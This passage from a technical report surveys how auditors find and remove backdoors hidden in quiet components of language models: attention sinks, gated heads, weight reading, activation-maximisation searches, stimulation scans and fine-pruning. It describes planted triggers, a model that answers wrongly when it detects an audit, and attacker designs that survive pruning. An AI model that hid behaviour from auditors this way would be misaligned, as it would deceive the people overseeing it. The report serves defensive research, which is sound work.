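They proved each half of this loop for a simplified version of the model. When the value vector is held at a small constant, the start token's attention score grows like ½ log t, where t is training time, so its exponential, which determines the attention weight, grows like √t. When the attention scores are held at a high value, the value vector shrinks to roughly 1/√V of its original length, where V is the vocabulary size, or about an eighth for 64 characters. What remains adds the same amount to every character's output score, so it doesn't change the prediction.

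Saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model, followed a similar pattern during training. In a late layer, the share of attention on sink tokens rose quickly to between 90% and 100%, and the value vectors of those tokens shrank between training steps 10,000 and 100,000. A full stop served as a second sink in this model.

The explanation assumes that the model predicts well without the head on the inputs in question, and that the value vectors of ordinary tokens stay large because the head uses them for something else. If the second assumption holds in a large model, a head that develops a sink has a function on other inputs. Guo and colleagues proved this only for their simplified model, and the proof does not rule out sinks forming in other ways, including in heads with no function.

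### Two heads with a known condition

Guo and colleagues found that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, counting both from zero, is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia. (The head appears as "L16H26" in one sentence of their paper, but as 25 in the figure and the other mentions.) They confirmed its role by setting its value vectors to zero, which clearly worsened the model's predictions on GitHub text but had little effect on Wikipedia text.

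Head 28 in the same layer has the opposite preference and is more active on Wikipedia. Head 20, also in that layer, is dormant on some inputs and active on others, but its behaviour doesn't differ between the two sources, and the researchers found it harder to interpret. A head that switches on and off for unknown reasons is therefore an ordinary finding and weak grounds for suspecting a backdoor.

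The condition that activates a head can be much narrower than a type of text. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open Google model, that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. In their example, the start token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest, so the head writes very little by default and a great deal after an apostrophe. They compare it to an "if-else" statement.

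This head would look idle on text without apostrophes. A backdoor could work the same way, with a password in place of the apostrophe, and an auditor who had never tried the password would see only the attention sink.

### When a sink is unavoidable

These examples show that conditional heads can use sinks, but not that they must. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that they must in one setting, a task where every sequence has a start token, one trigger at a random position and ordinary tokens elsewhere. Each token is a vector with three coordinates that mark its type. The other coordinates are zero in the start token and hold random content in all other tokens. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far, including the trigger but not the start token. At every other position, it must output zero. The model's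 error is its largest error at any position in any possible input.

- **Theorem 1, one softmax layer.** For any small ε and δ there is an error level η such that every model with error at most η behaves as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ, it gives the start token a weight of at least 1 − ε at every position except the trigger.
- **Theorem 2, several softmax layers.** If the error is low enough and the trigger is in third position or later, then with probability at least 1 − δ at least one layer gives the start token a weight of at least 1 − ε at some position that is neither the start nor the trigger.
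- **Theorem 3, ReLU attention.** A one-layer model can solve the task with zero error and give the start token zero weight at every position except the trigger.

ReLU attention sets each negative score to zero and divides by the number of tokens, so its weights don't have to sum to 1. At positions without the trigger, the model can make all the weights zero.

The proof of the first theorem works by contradiction. Let V be the matrix that maps a token to the vector the head would output if all its attention weight were on that token.

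1. At the first position the head can attend only to the start token, and the correct output is zero. The start token's value vector must therefore be no longer than η, so the task itself forces a value-state drain.
2. Suppose that away from the trigger the head sometimes leaves a weight of at least γ on an ordinary token z. Its output there must also be close to zero. By looking at short sequences, Ran-Milo shows that tokens can't achieve this by cancelling each other out, so each contribution must be tiny by itself. The length of Vz is then at most a constant times η/γ.
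3. The content is random, so the tokens that V shrinks in this way must include a pair, z and z′, that differ by a fixed amount in one content coordinate and match in all the others.
4. Put each of them between the start token and the same trigger t. The correct outputs are (z + t)/2 and (z′ + t)/2, which differ by (z − z′)/2.
5. The start token, z and z′ all contribute almost nothing, so both of the model's outputs are close to multiples of Vt. The coordinate in step 3 can be chosen so that the correct outputs differ in a direction that multiples of Vt can't reproduce. At least one output must then be wrong by an amount that doesn't shrink as η does, which contradicts the low error.

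The head uses the value vectors of ordinary tokens when the trigger arrives, so those vectors can't be zero. For the head to have no effect at other times, its attention has to go to the start token, which is the only alternative to ordinary tokens.

Ran-Milo's experiments agree with the theorems. At non-trigger positions, single-layer softmax models trained on 16-token sequences put nearly all their attention on the start token, while ReLU models put almost none there. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer had no sink even though the model solved the task, which the second theorem allows.

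The theorems cover only models made entirely of attention layers, where the target output is exactly zero except at the trigger. A full transformer also has blocks of neurons, which could cancel an attention head's output, and an attacker may tolerate a small output on ordinary text. It remains an open question whether a sink is strictly necessary in such a model.

### What an auditor can infer

The first theorem shows that a conditional function implies a sink. An auditor usually wants to infer the function from the sink, which the theorem doesn't support. A head may attend to the first token on every tested input because it has no function, because it responds only to an apostrophe, or because it responds only to a password.

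Sinks are also too common to narrow the search much. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads in three Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. These made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model.

Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 heads in the smallest model carries a hidden function, each head is equally likely to be the one, and the head that carries it always has a sink on ordinary text. Learning that a particular head has a sink then raises the probability that it carries the function from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 471. In the largest model, which has 16,128 heads, the probability rises only to about 1 in 12,600.

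A sink doesn't prove that a head is idle, either. In the smallest of these models, roughly 471 heads have strong sinks, far more than the 175 or so per question that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove with little loss of accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different inputs, but it suggests that many heads with strong sinks contribute something even on ordinary questions.

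A head without a sink can still take part in a conditional function, because the second theorem guarantees only that a sink appears somewhere in the network.

The value vectors are more informative. If a head's value vectors are close to zero for every token, it writes little wherever it attends. This does not prove the head is idle, because value vectors also depend on the input, and an untested input could make them larger. If only the sink's value vector is small and the others are large, as in the apostrophe head, the head could write a great deal if its attention moved, but an auditor still does not know whether any input would move it.

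The way an auditor formats the input can also affect whether heads show sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with a special start token always in first position. When they left it out at test time, the share of heads with sinks fell from 91% to 0.05%, and the loss (prediction error) rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Test software that omits the start token could therefore make dormant heads look active in a model that no longer works properly.

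### Competing explanations of what sinks do

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, includes several explanations for sinks besides the need for an off state. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing by slowing the blending of information between tokens. Each attention layer blends some of this information, and after many layers, or over a long text, the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. When the researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if the start token was missing.

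Sun and colleagues think the model learns to use sinks as a makeshift gate on how much each head contributes, and that sinks also bias some heads towards nearby words. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch many times, usually changing one thing at a time, and recorded what share of heads had sinks.

| Change from the standard model | Heads with sinks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.0% |
| Twice as much training text | 63.3% |
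| Head size reduced from 128 numbers to 8 | 4.1% |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% |
| Training only on predictions at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% |

The extra normalisation cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but hardly changed the share of sinks. Massive activations and sinks can therefore occur separately, so an auditor can't use one as a substitute for the other.

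The two explanations conflict over the effect of maximum text length in training. In the small models that Barbero and colleagues trained, sinks were almost absent at a maximum of 128 tokens and became common as the maximum grew, as expected if longer texts need more protection from mixing. Sun and colleagues found little difference in sink rate between maximums of 256 and 4,096 tokens (42.1% and 46.0%). Sinks largely disappeared when they excluded predictions near the start of the text, where little context is available, from the training objective. That result is hard to reconcile with over-mixing as the main cause, though the models in the two studies differed greatly in size and training.

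For an auditor, the more important difference is what a head with a sink does. If Sun and colleagues are right, some of these heads process nearby words while the sink absorbs attention that would otherwise go to distant ones. Such a head may give most of its attention to the first token and still do useful work on every sentence.

The results also show that the number of sinks depends heavily on how a model was trained. The model trained only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 had fewer than a third as many sinks as the standard model but predicted text equally well. An unusual number of sinks in a suspect model is therefore poor evidence of tampering.

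### Models with gated attention

Some newer models have an explicit off switch. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 designs and got the best results by multiplying each head's output by a gate:

gated output = y ⊙ σ(xW)

Here y is the head's usual output, x is the current token's normalised vector from the residual stream, and W is a learned matrix. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. When the gate is near zero, the head writes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

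With this gate, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gates were mostly shut, with an average value of 0.116 and most values close to zero. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so it could never close, the first token's share rose back to 45.1%. Sun and colleagues found that a gate works only if it responds to the current input. A separate gate for each head cut the share of heads with sinks to 6.4% when it depended on the input, but only to 41.3% when it was fixed. Both results support the view that sinks serve largely as an off switch.

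Kim, Shin and Park (2026) note in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that Qwen3-Next, a production model, has adopted this design. In such a model, scores based on first-token attention can miss most of the quiet heads. A head may attend to meaningful words, and so look active, while its gate discards nearly all of its output. A conditional head can also stay dormant without a sink. Ran-Milo's theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that no gate follows the attention.

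Auditors therefore need to measure a head's output after the gate. In a gated model with one billion parameters, Kim and colleagues found that the main patterns in the attention output kept less than 5% of their energy after the gate. Because energy is the square of length, measuring before the gate would make these patterns look more than four times as large as they are in the head's final output.

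A head's average gate value can also hide a gate that opens only on rare inputs. In the best-performing design, every number in a head's output has its own gate. In one of the models that Qiu and colleagues tested, each head outputs 128 numbers. If one of its gates opens fully on a rare input and the other 127 stay shut, the head's average gate value on that input is below 0.01. The largest gate value therefore matters as well as the average, as it does with measured effects.

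A simpler design with one gate per head is easier to inspect. The gate opens when a weighted sum of the numbers in x is high enough, and the auditor can read the weights directly from W. From the weights, the auditor can tell which direction in the residual stream opens the gate, but not which text, if any, would move x in that direction. The head's output also depends on its attention pattern, because an open gate passes on only what the head has collected.

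## Finding inputs that make a quiet component act

The auditor next looks for a text that activates the quiet component, which often also shows what the component is for. The auditor can run a wide range of text through the model, read the condition from the component's weights, or design an input to activate the component. Each method takes more work per component than the one before, so it makes sense to save the later ones for components that are still unexplained.

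### Running varied text

1. Collect text of many kinds, including code, many languages, repeated passages, long documents, chats and tool calls.
2. Run the model over all of it. For every component, save the handful of inputs that produced the largest outputs, and the token where each one occurred.
3. Ablate the component on those inputs and measure its effect, because a large output may change nothing.
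4. Work out what the inputs have in common, then test the guess on new text with and without that feature.

*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) compares searching a large dataset for inputs that activate a component with constructing such inputs. A single scan of the dataset can be used for thousands of components, whereas the compute needed to construct inputs grows with each component studied.

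The kinds of text on the list match things that ordinary components do. Repeated passages, for instance, activate induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. If the text contained "kite moss seven" and has just reached "kite moss" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "seven" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. When nothing repeats, the head has nothing to copy and can attend to a sink instead. An auditor can test for induction heads by pasting in the same 50 random tokens twice. The first copy is the control, since the second differs only in being a repeat.

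Retrieval heads fetch a detail from far back in a long text. An auditor can activate one by putting a made-up fact, such as a locker number, in the middle of a long report and asking for it at the end. The same report without the question serves as the control. Language-specific neurons act mainly on text in one language, so the best test uses translations of a single passage, which keep the subject constant. The test inputs should also include chat and tool formats, because plain web text rarely contains the markers that open a user's turn or the brackets around a tool call.

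These functions all act only under a narrow condition, as a backdoor does. They are harmless because the effect suits the condition. A repeated phrase leads to its usual continuation, and a question leads to the answer in the document.

Half a million neurons have too many saved inputs for people to read, so researchers have a language model describe them. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, traces the practice to a project that labelled every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Newer systems produce more than one label per neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a description into separate activation conditions, which suits neurons that respond to several unrelated things. *ADAG* (2026) uses one prompt to describe what activates a neuron and another to describe what the neuron contributes to the output. An auditor needs both descriptions because either the condition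 or the effect can be unusual on its own, and these are different findings.

This search misses any condition absent from the text, and it can also return a condition that is wrong or too narrow. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder feature whose strongest dataset examples all suggested recent celebrities. Purpose-built inputs about famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another feature mostly fires on the number "1", but its published description misled GPT-4o when the model was used to write activating text.

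### Reading the condition from the weights

A component's parameters hold at least part of its condition. In most current models, a neuron computes

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the normalised vector from the residual stream, and g and u are two lists of learned weights. SiLU is close to zero when its input is strongly negative, so g largely determines whether the neuron fires, while u sets the sign of its output and contributes to the size. According to Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, when weights have no effect on an input, it is often because they read from directions at right angles to the current vector, so the product is zero.

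The quickest way to read g is to project it onto the vocabulary, which gives every token a score, and list the highest-scoring tokens. This doesn't require running the model, but the list can be worthless. When Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) repeatedly took the top tokens from neurons in Gemma 2 2B, the results were no better than chance. Many neurons respond to several concepts, and a single list mixes them.

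Their own method, ROTATE, which they present in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tries to separate the concepts. It looks for vectors close to the neuron's weights whose scores concentrate on a few tokens. The measure of concentration is kurtosis: the average fourth power of the scores' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If one token in 1,000 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 998. For a weight vector w, ROTATE searches for a vector v that minimises

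loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first part rewards concentration, the second keeps v pointing roughly the same way as w, and λ sets the balance between them. After finding a vector, the method masks the tokens that dominated it and searches again, up to 50 times per weight vector. A language model then describes each result.

The researchers tested each description by having a language model write 40 texts that fitted it and 40 that didn't, then checking whether the neuron fired more strongly on the first set. In two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B, 46% to 71% of descriptions passed, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Removing one of the vectors from a neuron's weights pushed the neuron's activation towards zero on matching inputs and barely changed it on others.

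These rates are probably too optimistic for a neuron that has never fired. ROTATE finds its vectors without running the model, but the descriptions also drew on activating examples from two million tokens of text, and a silent neuron has no such examples. The method also masks "glitch tokens", which were very rare in the model's training data and would otherwise dominate the search. The mask makes sense for ordinary neurons, but such a rare token is also a plausible trigger, so an auditor should repeat the search without the mask.

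An attention head has two tables to read instead of one. Let e be a token's vector on the way into the model and o the vector that gives its score on the way out:

attention from token q to token k = e(q) · W_QK · e(k)

promotion of token t after attending to token s = e(s) · W_VO · o(t)

The first table describes when the head attends to something, and the second describes what it then writes. With Llama 3.1's 130,000-token vocabulary, each table has about 17 billion entries per head, so an auditor needs a way to pick out the informative rows.

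Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, did this for the second table. For each head, they found the 30 tokens whose vectors W_VO enlarges most, paired each with the five tokens that the head promotes most for it, and asked GPT-4o whether the pairs showed a pattern. GPT-4o found one in 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. Some heads capitalise words, some complete word fragments ("inhib" to "inhibition"), and some go from a unit of time to the next one up (day to month, month to year). In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern was present.

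The researchers also checked that such heads matter when the model runs. When they removed the heads that map countries to capitals from Pythia 12B, accuracy on questions about capitals fell from 97% to 0%, while accuracy on unrelated tasks barely changed. Removing random heads instead left accuracy on capitals at 95%. The effects were less specific for other functions. For example, removing the heads that turn adjectives into comparatives also cut performance on control tasks from 92% to 63%. Each test could remove up to 150 heads together, so the results show the effect of a group but give little evidence about any single head.

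Reading the weights reveals a head that names capitals even if the test text mentions no countries. In GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, Elhelo and Geva identified all the name-copying and capital-city heads that earlier studies had reported, plus 25 and 46 more that those studies had missed. Training rewards any ability that improves predictions on uncommon text, so a large model should contain many functions like these, whereas a backdoor exists only if somebody planted it. A quiet component picked at random is therefore far more likely to have an ordinary explanation than to be part of a backdoor.

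An auditor who stops after finding one harmless function for a component may miss a second function. Elhelo and Geva found that 38% of the heads they classified in GPT-2 XL, and 11% of those in Llama-3.1-70B, had functions from more than one category, such as translation and factual knowledge.

### Conditions that the weights don't show

The second table shows what a head would write, but an auditor trying to make the head act needs the first, which is harder to read. Token position also matters. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B acts only when the apostrophe comes immediately before the current token, and a table of token pairs doesn't record distance. Functions can also spread across heads. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a small four-layer model into simple parts, training them so that the parts an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen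 to do the most damage. Most of the parts they found in the attention layers span several heads. One pair detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is", and reading one head at a time would show only fragments of that detector.

A more basic problem is that the projection compares weights only with single-token vectors, while beyond the first layer the residual stream also contains the output of earlier components. Induction heads are the standard example. An earlier head records at each position which token came before it, and the induction head attends to positions where that record matches the current token. A query-key table computed for the induction head from token vectors alone can miss this match entirely.

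A planted trigger can also be hard to find from the weights of the neurons that act on it. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon, a family of models whose developers trained them to switch from English to French or German after a fixed three-word phrase. According to earlier work on the French trigger, heads in the first layers gather the phrase into its last token. The signal then travels through the middle layers in directions that ordinary tests for language don't detect, and neurons in the final layer turn it into French. Projecting those final neurons' weights onto the vocabulary would be unlikely to reveal the phrase.

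The auditor then has to work backwards from the direction a neuron reads, looking for earlier components that write in that direction and investigating what activates them. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) cites related work on finding attention heads in different layers whose weights align. But each step back adds candidates, and an error at one step misdirects all the later ones.

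Weights can also look suspicious without revealing which inputs trigger a hidden function. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that dormant neurons can hold a planted function, and a weight audit flagged 91.4% of the altered models at a false-positive rate of 9.7%.

### Building an input to order

Activation maximisation, the method that uses the most compute, starts with a prompt and keeps changing it to make the chosen component more active. The search needs a quantity that rises gradually as the prompt gets closer to the condition that activates the component. A quiet component's output is often the wrong choice because it is flat almost everywhere.

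The two-input neuron from the start of the report shows why. With a bias of −1.9, it outputs zero except in a tiny triangle of inputs, so at nearly every starting point the output is flat and can't guide a search. But the sum inside the ReLU, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1.9, rises with x₁ and falls with x₂ at every point, so increasing it leads to the corner (1, 0), where the neuron fires.

| Component | Quantity to maximise | Why not its output |
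|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron | The sum before the ReLU | The output is exactly zero, so small changes to the input don't register |
| Head with a strong sink | The score of another token minus the sink's score | Softmax flattens the weights when one score is far ahead |
| Expert | The router's score for it, minus the lowest score that gets an expert chosen | An expert that the router doesn't choose never runs |

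Text adds a second difficulty, because it comes in whole tokens and can't change by small amounts. Twelve tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 2.4 × 10⁵⁶ prompts. A method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, first developed to make models produce content they normally refuse to write, uses gradients to estimate which single-token replacements would help and tests a sample of them. Thompson and colleagues extended it into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, which also tries to keep the text fluent. It scores a prompt t as

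score(t) = activation(t) − λ × (average surprise per token)

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it, so gibberish scores badly when λ is large. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Start with eight random 12-token prompts and eight values of λ, from 0.1 to 10.
2. For each prompt, use gradients to pick the 512 most promising replacements at every position.
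3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, changing one token in each copy to one of those replacements.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies and keep the best for each λ.
5. Repeat 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt, to escape from dead ends.

The result is a series of prompts ranging from readable text with moderate activation to nonsense with high activation. For one neuron in Pythia-12B, the best prompts contained phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", the Spanish word "ejemplo", and misspellings such as "exmaple". The neuron responded even more strongly to combinations like "i.e. for example", which an auditor would rarely find in a dataset. Replacing each token in a prompt, one at a time, shows which tokens the neuron's activation depends on. This neuron's function is harmless, but only its strongest activations make that clear. Nearly every prompt that activated it above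 5 had to do with examples, while many kinds of unrelated prompts activated it more weakly.

Inputs built to activate a component usually do so more strongly than text from a dataset. Graham and colleagues chose 205 sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model. For each feature, they compared prompts from Evolutionary Prompt Optimization with the training-corpus examples that activated it most strongly. The built prompts produced stronger activation in about 95% of cases.

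### Dead ends and gibberish

The search often stops at a prompt that no single replacement improves, even though a much better prompt exists. Thompson and colleagues ran their search on the "example" neuron 60 times from different random starts, and the highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. An auditor who made only the worst of those runs would have seen only weak, unrelated activity and missed what the neuron does.

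In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) investigated why this happens. They found that the gradient estimates were noisy. Among the replacements tested, lower-ranked ones were about as likely to help as top-ranked ones, although the largest gains tended to come from the top. Even when runs began with the same prompt, their final activations typically differed by 20% of the feature's highest activation on dataset text. Their algorithm first builds several separate groups of prompts from likely next words. It then alternates between gradient-based replacements and words the model suggests, keeping the groups separate so that one mediocre solution can't displace the rest. It beat Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 70.4% of 486 features in Gemma 2 2B.

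A run takes about 80 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, one run for each of the roughly 5,630 dead neurons that Dewulf and colleagues counted in Rnj-1 would take about five days, and one for each of the model's 524,288 neurons would take about 16 months. The real times would be longer because Rnj-1 is larger than Gemma 2 2B, and any repeats to guard against dead ends would add to them.

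Researchers disagree about whether the text should be fluent. Cardoso and colleagues found that a fluency penalty lowered the activation reached by Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and three human raters found the resulting prompts no easier to interpret. Graham and colleagues value fluency because a readable prompt is more likely to turn up in real use. Whether fluency counts also affects which algorithm looks better. Graham and colleagues count only prompts within a normal range of fluency, and in their benchmark Evolutionary Prompt Optimization beats the older Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 92.4% of features. Cardoso and colleagues count raw activation, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient wins on 63.2%.

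An auditor has reason to run the search both with and without a penalty on unlikely text. A fluent prompt that activates a component is better evidence about ordinary use, but if the condition is an arbitrary string, the penalty pushes the search away from it.

Neither benchmark gives much evidence about components that have never fired. Graham and colleagues left out features that fire on fewer than one token in 100,000, and Cardoso and colleagues scored each prompt against the feature's best dataset examples, so every feature they tested had such examples. A rare condition that needs several tokens together is much harder to find, because a prompt with only some of them may produce no response. Graham and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched for planted passwords by maximising the unwanted output. They recovered a one-word password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered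 one of two or three words.

Searching for inputs that maximise activity inside the model, instead of a particular output, can help a great deal. Another of the researchers' models gives wrong answers when a system log suggests an audit. Searching for inputs that maximised the wrong answers never recovered this kind of trigger. The researchers then trained a probe, a direction in the model's activity that distinguishes prompts with the trigger from those without it. Maximising activity along that direction produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. Training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor won't have. An auditor could target a quiet component without any examples, provided the component responds to partial matches and happens to be the right one.

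### When a component fires and nothing changes

An input can activate a component without changing the model's answer. Antoun and colleagues tested for the two effects separately. They first looked for features that fire on the trigger phrase but not on ordinary translation requests or other text, and scored each feature with F1. This score combines the share of a feature's firings that occur on the trigger with the share of triggers it catches, and equals 1 when both are perfect. They then tested whether the features control the answer by ablating them on triggered prompts and adding them to prompts without the trigger.

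In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature for the German trigger had an F1 of 0.946. Yet ablating the candidate features lowered the share of German answers by only 2 percentage points, and adding one produced German in only 7% of cases. The best feature for the French trigger had the same F1, but ablation lowered the share of French answers by 38 points, and adding a feature produced French 95% of the time. The researchers suggest that German is harder to induce because it made up less than 1% of the training text. Across the model, features from the outputs of attention layers and neuron blocks often detected the trigger well but had little control over the answer, while residual stream features were more likely to both detect the trigger and control the answer.

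Once a search finds an input that activates a component, the auditor has to ablate the component again, this time on that input, to measure its effect on the model's output. Even if the effect is small, a component that reliably detects a strange phrase shows that the model has learned to recognise the phrase, and another component may act on it.

### Artificial Brain Stimulation

An older method, Artificial Brain Stimulation, starts the search from a neuron's effect on the output. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) scanned image classifiers for backdoors by setting neurons to chosen values and observing the output, without first finding an input that would produce those values.

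The scan runs ordinary images through the classifier, varies one neuron while holding the others fixed, and records how each label's score changes. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) calls the resulting curve the neuron stimulation function. If some range of values raises the score of the same label whatever the image shows, the scan flags the neuron and builds a trigger for it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains that this trigger should be small and activate the flagged neuron strongly while disturbing the other neurons in its layer as little as possible. This second step matters because a neuron for a strong natural feature, such as antlers, can also push every image towards one label. If the trigger works on other images, the scan reports a backdoor.

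Liu, Lee and colleagues tested the method on 177 classifiers with backdoors and 144 without. It detected over 90% of the backdoors in most settings, using one sample image per label. They acknowledged that it assumes a single neuron alone can raise the target label's score. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) describes a case where the ranking of candidate neurons failed, placing the one that carried the backdoor 134th, far below the top ten.

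The idea only partly carries over to language models. A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so a neuron that always favours one of them stands out. A language model's payload may be a political slant or a series of tool calls, and no single output score measures either. The auditor may also force a component to a value that no input could produce. The neuron with a bias of −1.9 never outputs more than 0.1, so setting it to 10 could produce a large effect that no input could cause. To choose realistic values, an auditor would need to know how active the component can become, but has no measurements of this if the component stayed inactive on every test.

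## Removing quiet components, and what removal misses

If no search finds an input that activates a component, the auditor can still delete it permanently, which researchers call pruning. The auditor doesn't have to learn what the component does, because deleting a dead component doesn't harm the model and deleting one that carries a backdoor removes the backdoor. Pruning requires only some clean inputs (ordinary inputs without a trigger) and a score for the model's performance on them. The auditor doesn't need a trigger, a reference model or a guess about the payload. For some simple kinds of function, theorists have proved that a backdoor can be removed even when it can't be detected.

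Removing components that stay quiet on clean inputs may miss a backdoor that sits elsewhere, and may also remove something worth keeping. The argument for removal assumes that neither will happen.

### Pruning image and speech classifiers

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tested the idea on three backdoors from earlier research. A face recogniser trained on 1,283 people identified anyone in a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A recogniser of spoken digits gave the next digit up when the recording contained a certain noise. A traffic-sign detector misread signs that had a Post-it note on them. The pruning went as follows:

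1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan for local patterns).
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure accuracy on clean inputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until accuracy has dropped by more than 4%.

Pruning had roughly three phases. It first removed neurons that responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which didn't change accuracy or the attack success rate. It then removed neurons that responded only to triggered inputs, and the attack success rate fell while accuracy held steady. Finally, it removed neurons that the network needed for clean inputs, and accuracy dropped. By the stopping point, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

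A defender can't measure the attack success rate without the trigger. They can only measure accuracy, which stays nearly flat while the backdoor disappears. In these networks, the attack success rate did not collapse until 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. Removing only half of them would have preserved accuracy but very probably left the backdoor in place. In practice, the defender has to keep pruning until accuracy drops.

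Even then, the remaining 13% and 35% suggest that two of the backdoors relied partly on neurons that clean inputs also use. The traffic-sign attack was also harder to stop because any wrong label counted as a success.

This approach has fewer idle neurons to remove in current language models. Dewulf and colleagues judged only 1.1% of the neurons in Rnj-1 to be dead, so removing two thirds of a typical layer would mostly delete working neurons.

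### Adding retraining

An attacker who expects pruning can train a network to use the same neurons for both its normal behaviour and the backdoor, which makes pruning alone ineffective. In a face recogniser trained this way, pruning did not lower the attack success rate until accuracy had fallen below 23%.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg therefore fine-tuned the pruned network on clean inputs, a combination they called fine-pruning. It works better than either step alone because each step changes or removes neurons that the other leaves alone. Training adjusts a weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. The two-input neuron with a bias of −1.9 outputs zero for inputs outside its small triangle, and a tiny change to its weights leaves that output at zero, so training on those inputs doesn't alter the neuron, except through weight decay, a common setting that shrinks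 all weights slightly at every step. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore leaves a dormant backdoor neuron almost unchanged, but pruning deletes it. If the backdoor shares neurons with normal behaviour, pruning leaves them in place, but clean data activates them, so fine-tuning can overwrite the backdoor.

The table gives the attack success rates. "Shared" marks networks whose attacker put both behaviours in the same neurons.

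| Network | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, shared | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Speech, shared | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 29% |
| Traffic signs, shared | 90% | 42% | 37% |

Fine-pruning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points. Anticipating fine-pruning didn't help the attacker in the speech test, where a backdoor that shared neurons with the model's normal function did slightly worse than an ordinary backdoor.

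Retraining alone had seemed more effective a year earlier. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu and colleagues reported that triggers worked more than 99% of the time before retraining and less than 6% afterwards, while accuracy fell from 98% to 96%. Their network read handwritten digits, and the trigger was a printed 4. Printed and handwritten digits probably activate many of the same neurons, which would explain why retraining on clean data could weaken that backdoor.

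The 2018 experiments covered only convolutional networks with ReLU neurons, and Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg did not guarantee that the defence would stop a cleverer attacker.

### A precedent in chip design

The name "neural Trojan" comes from hardware Trojans, malicious changes to a chip that take effect only in rare conditions. Chip researchers had already tried removing circuitry that went unused during testing. Hicks and colleagues (2010) proposed an algorithm for this, Unused Circuit Identification, in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*.

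Suppose a processor keeps a flag that equals 1 when a program has full privileges, and the flag passes through a block of circuitry before the processor reads it. If the flag leaves the block unchanged in every test, a plain wire in place of the block would have passed the same tests. The algorithm marks such a block as suspicious.

The system that Hicks and colleagues built around this algorithm removed the suspicious circuitry and added logic that raised an exception whenever the removed circuitry would have mattered. Software then computed the result by another route. A mistaken removal therefore slowed the processor, but it still gave the right answer. A pruned network has no such fallback and loses the removed neuron's contribution.

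A year later, in *Defeating UCI*, Sturton and colleagues (2011) showed that the algorithm could miss malicious circuits. They exhaustively searched a class of small circuits and found some that would pass the tests, and in which the algorithm found nothing unused, but that would still misbehave on a secret input. They then used the results to build a working backdoor into an open-source processor.

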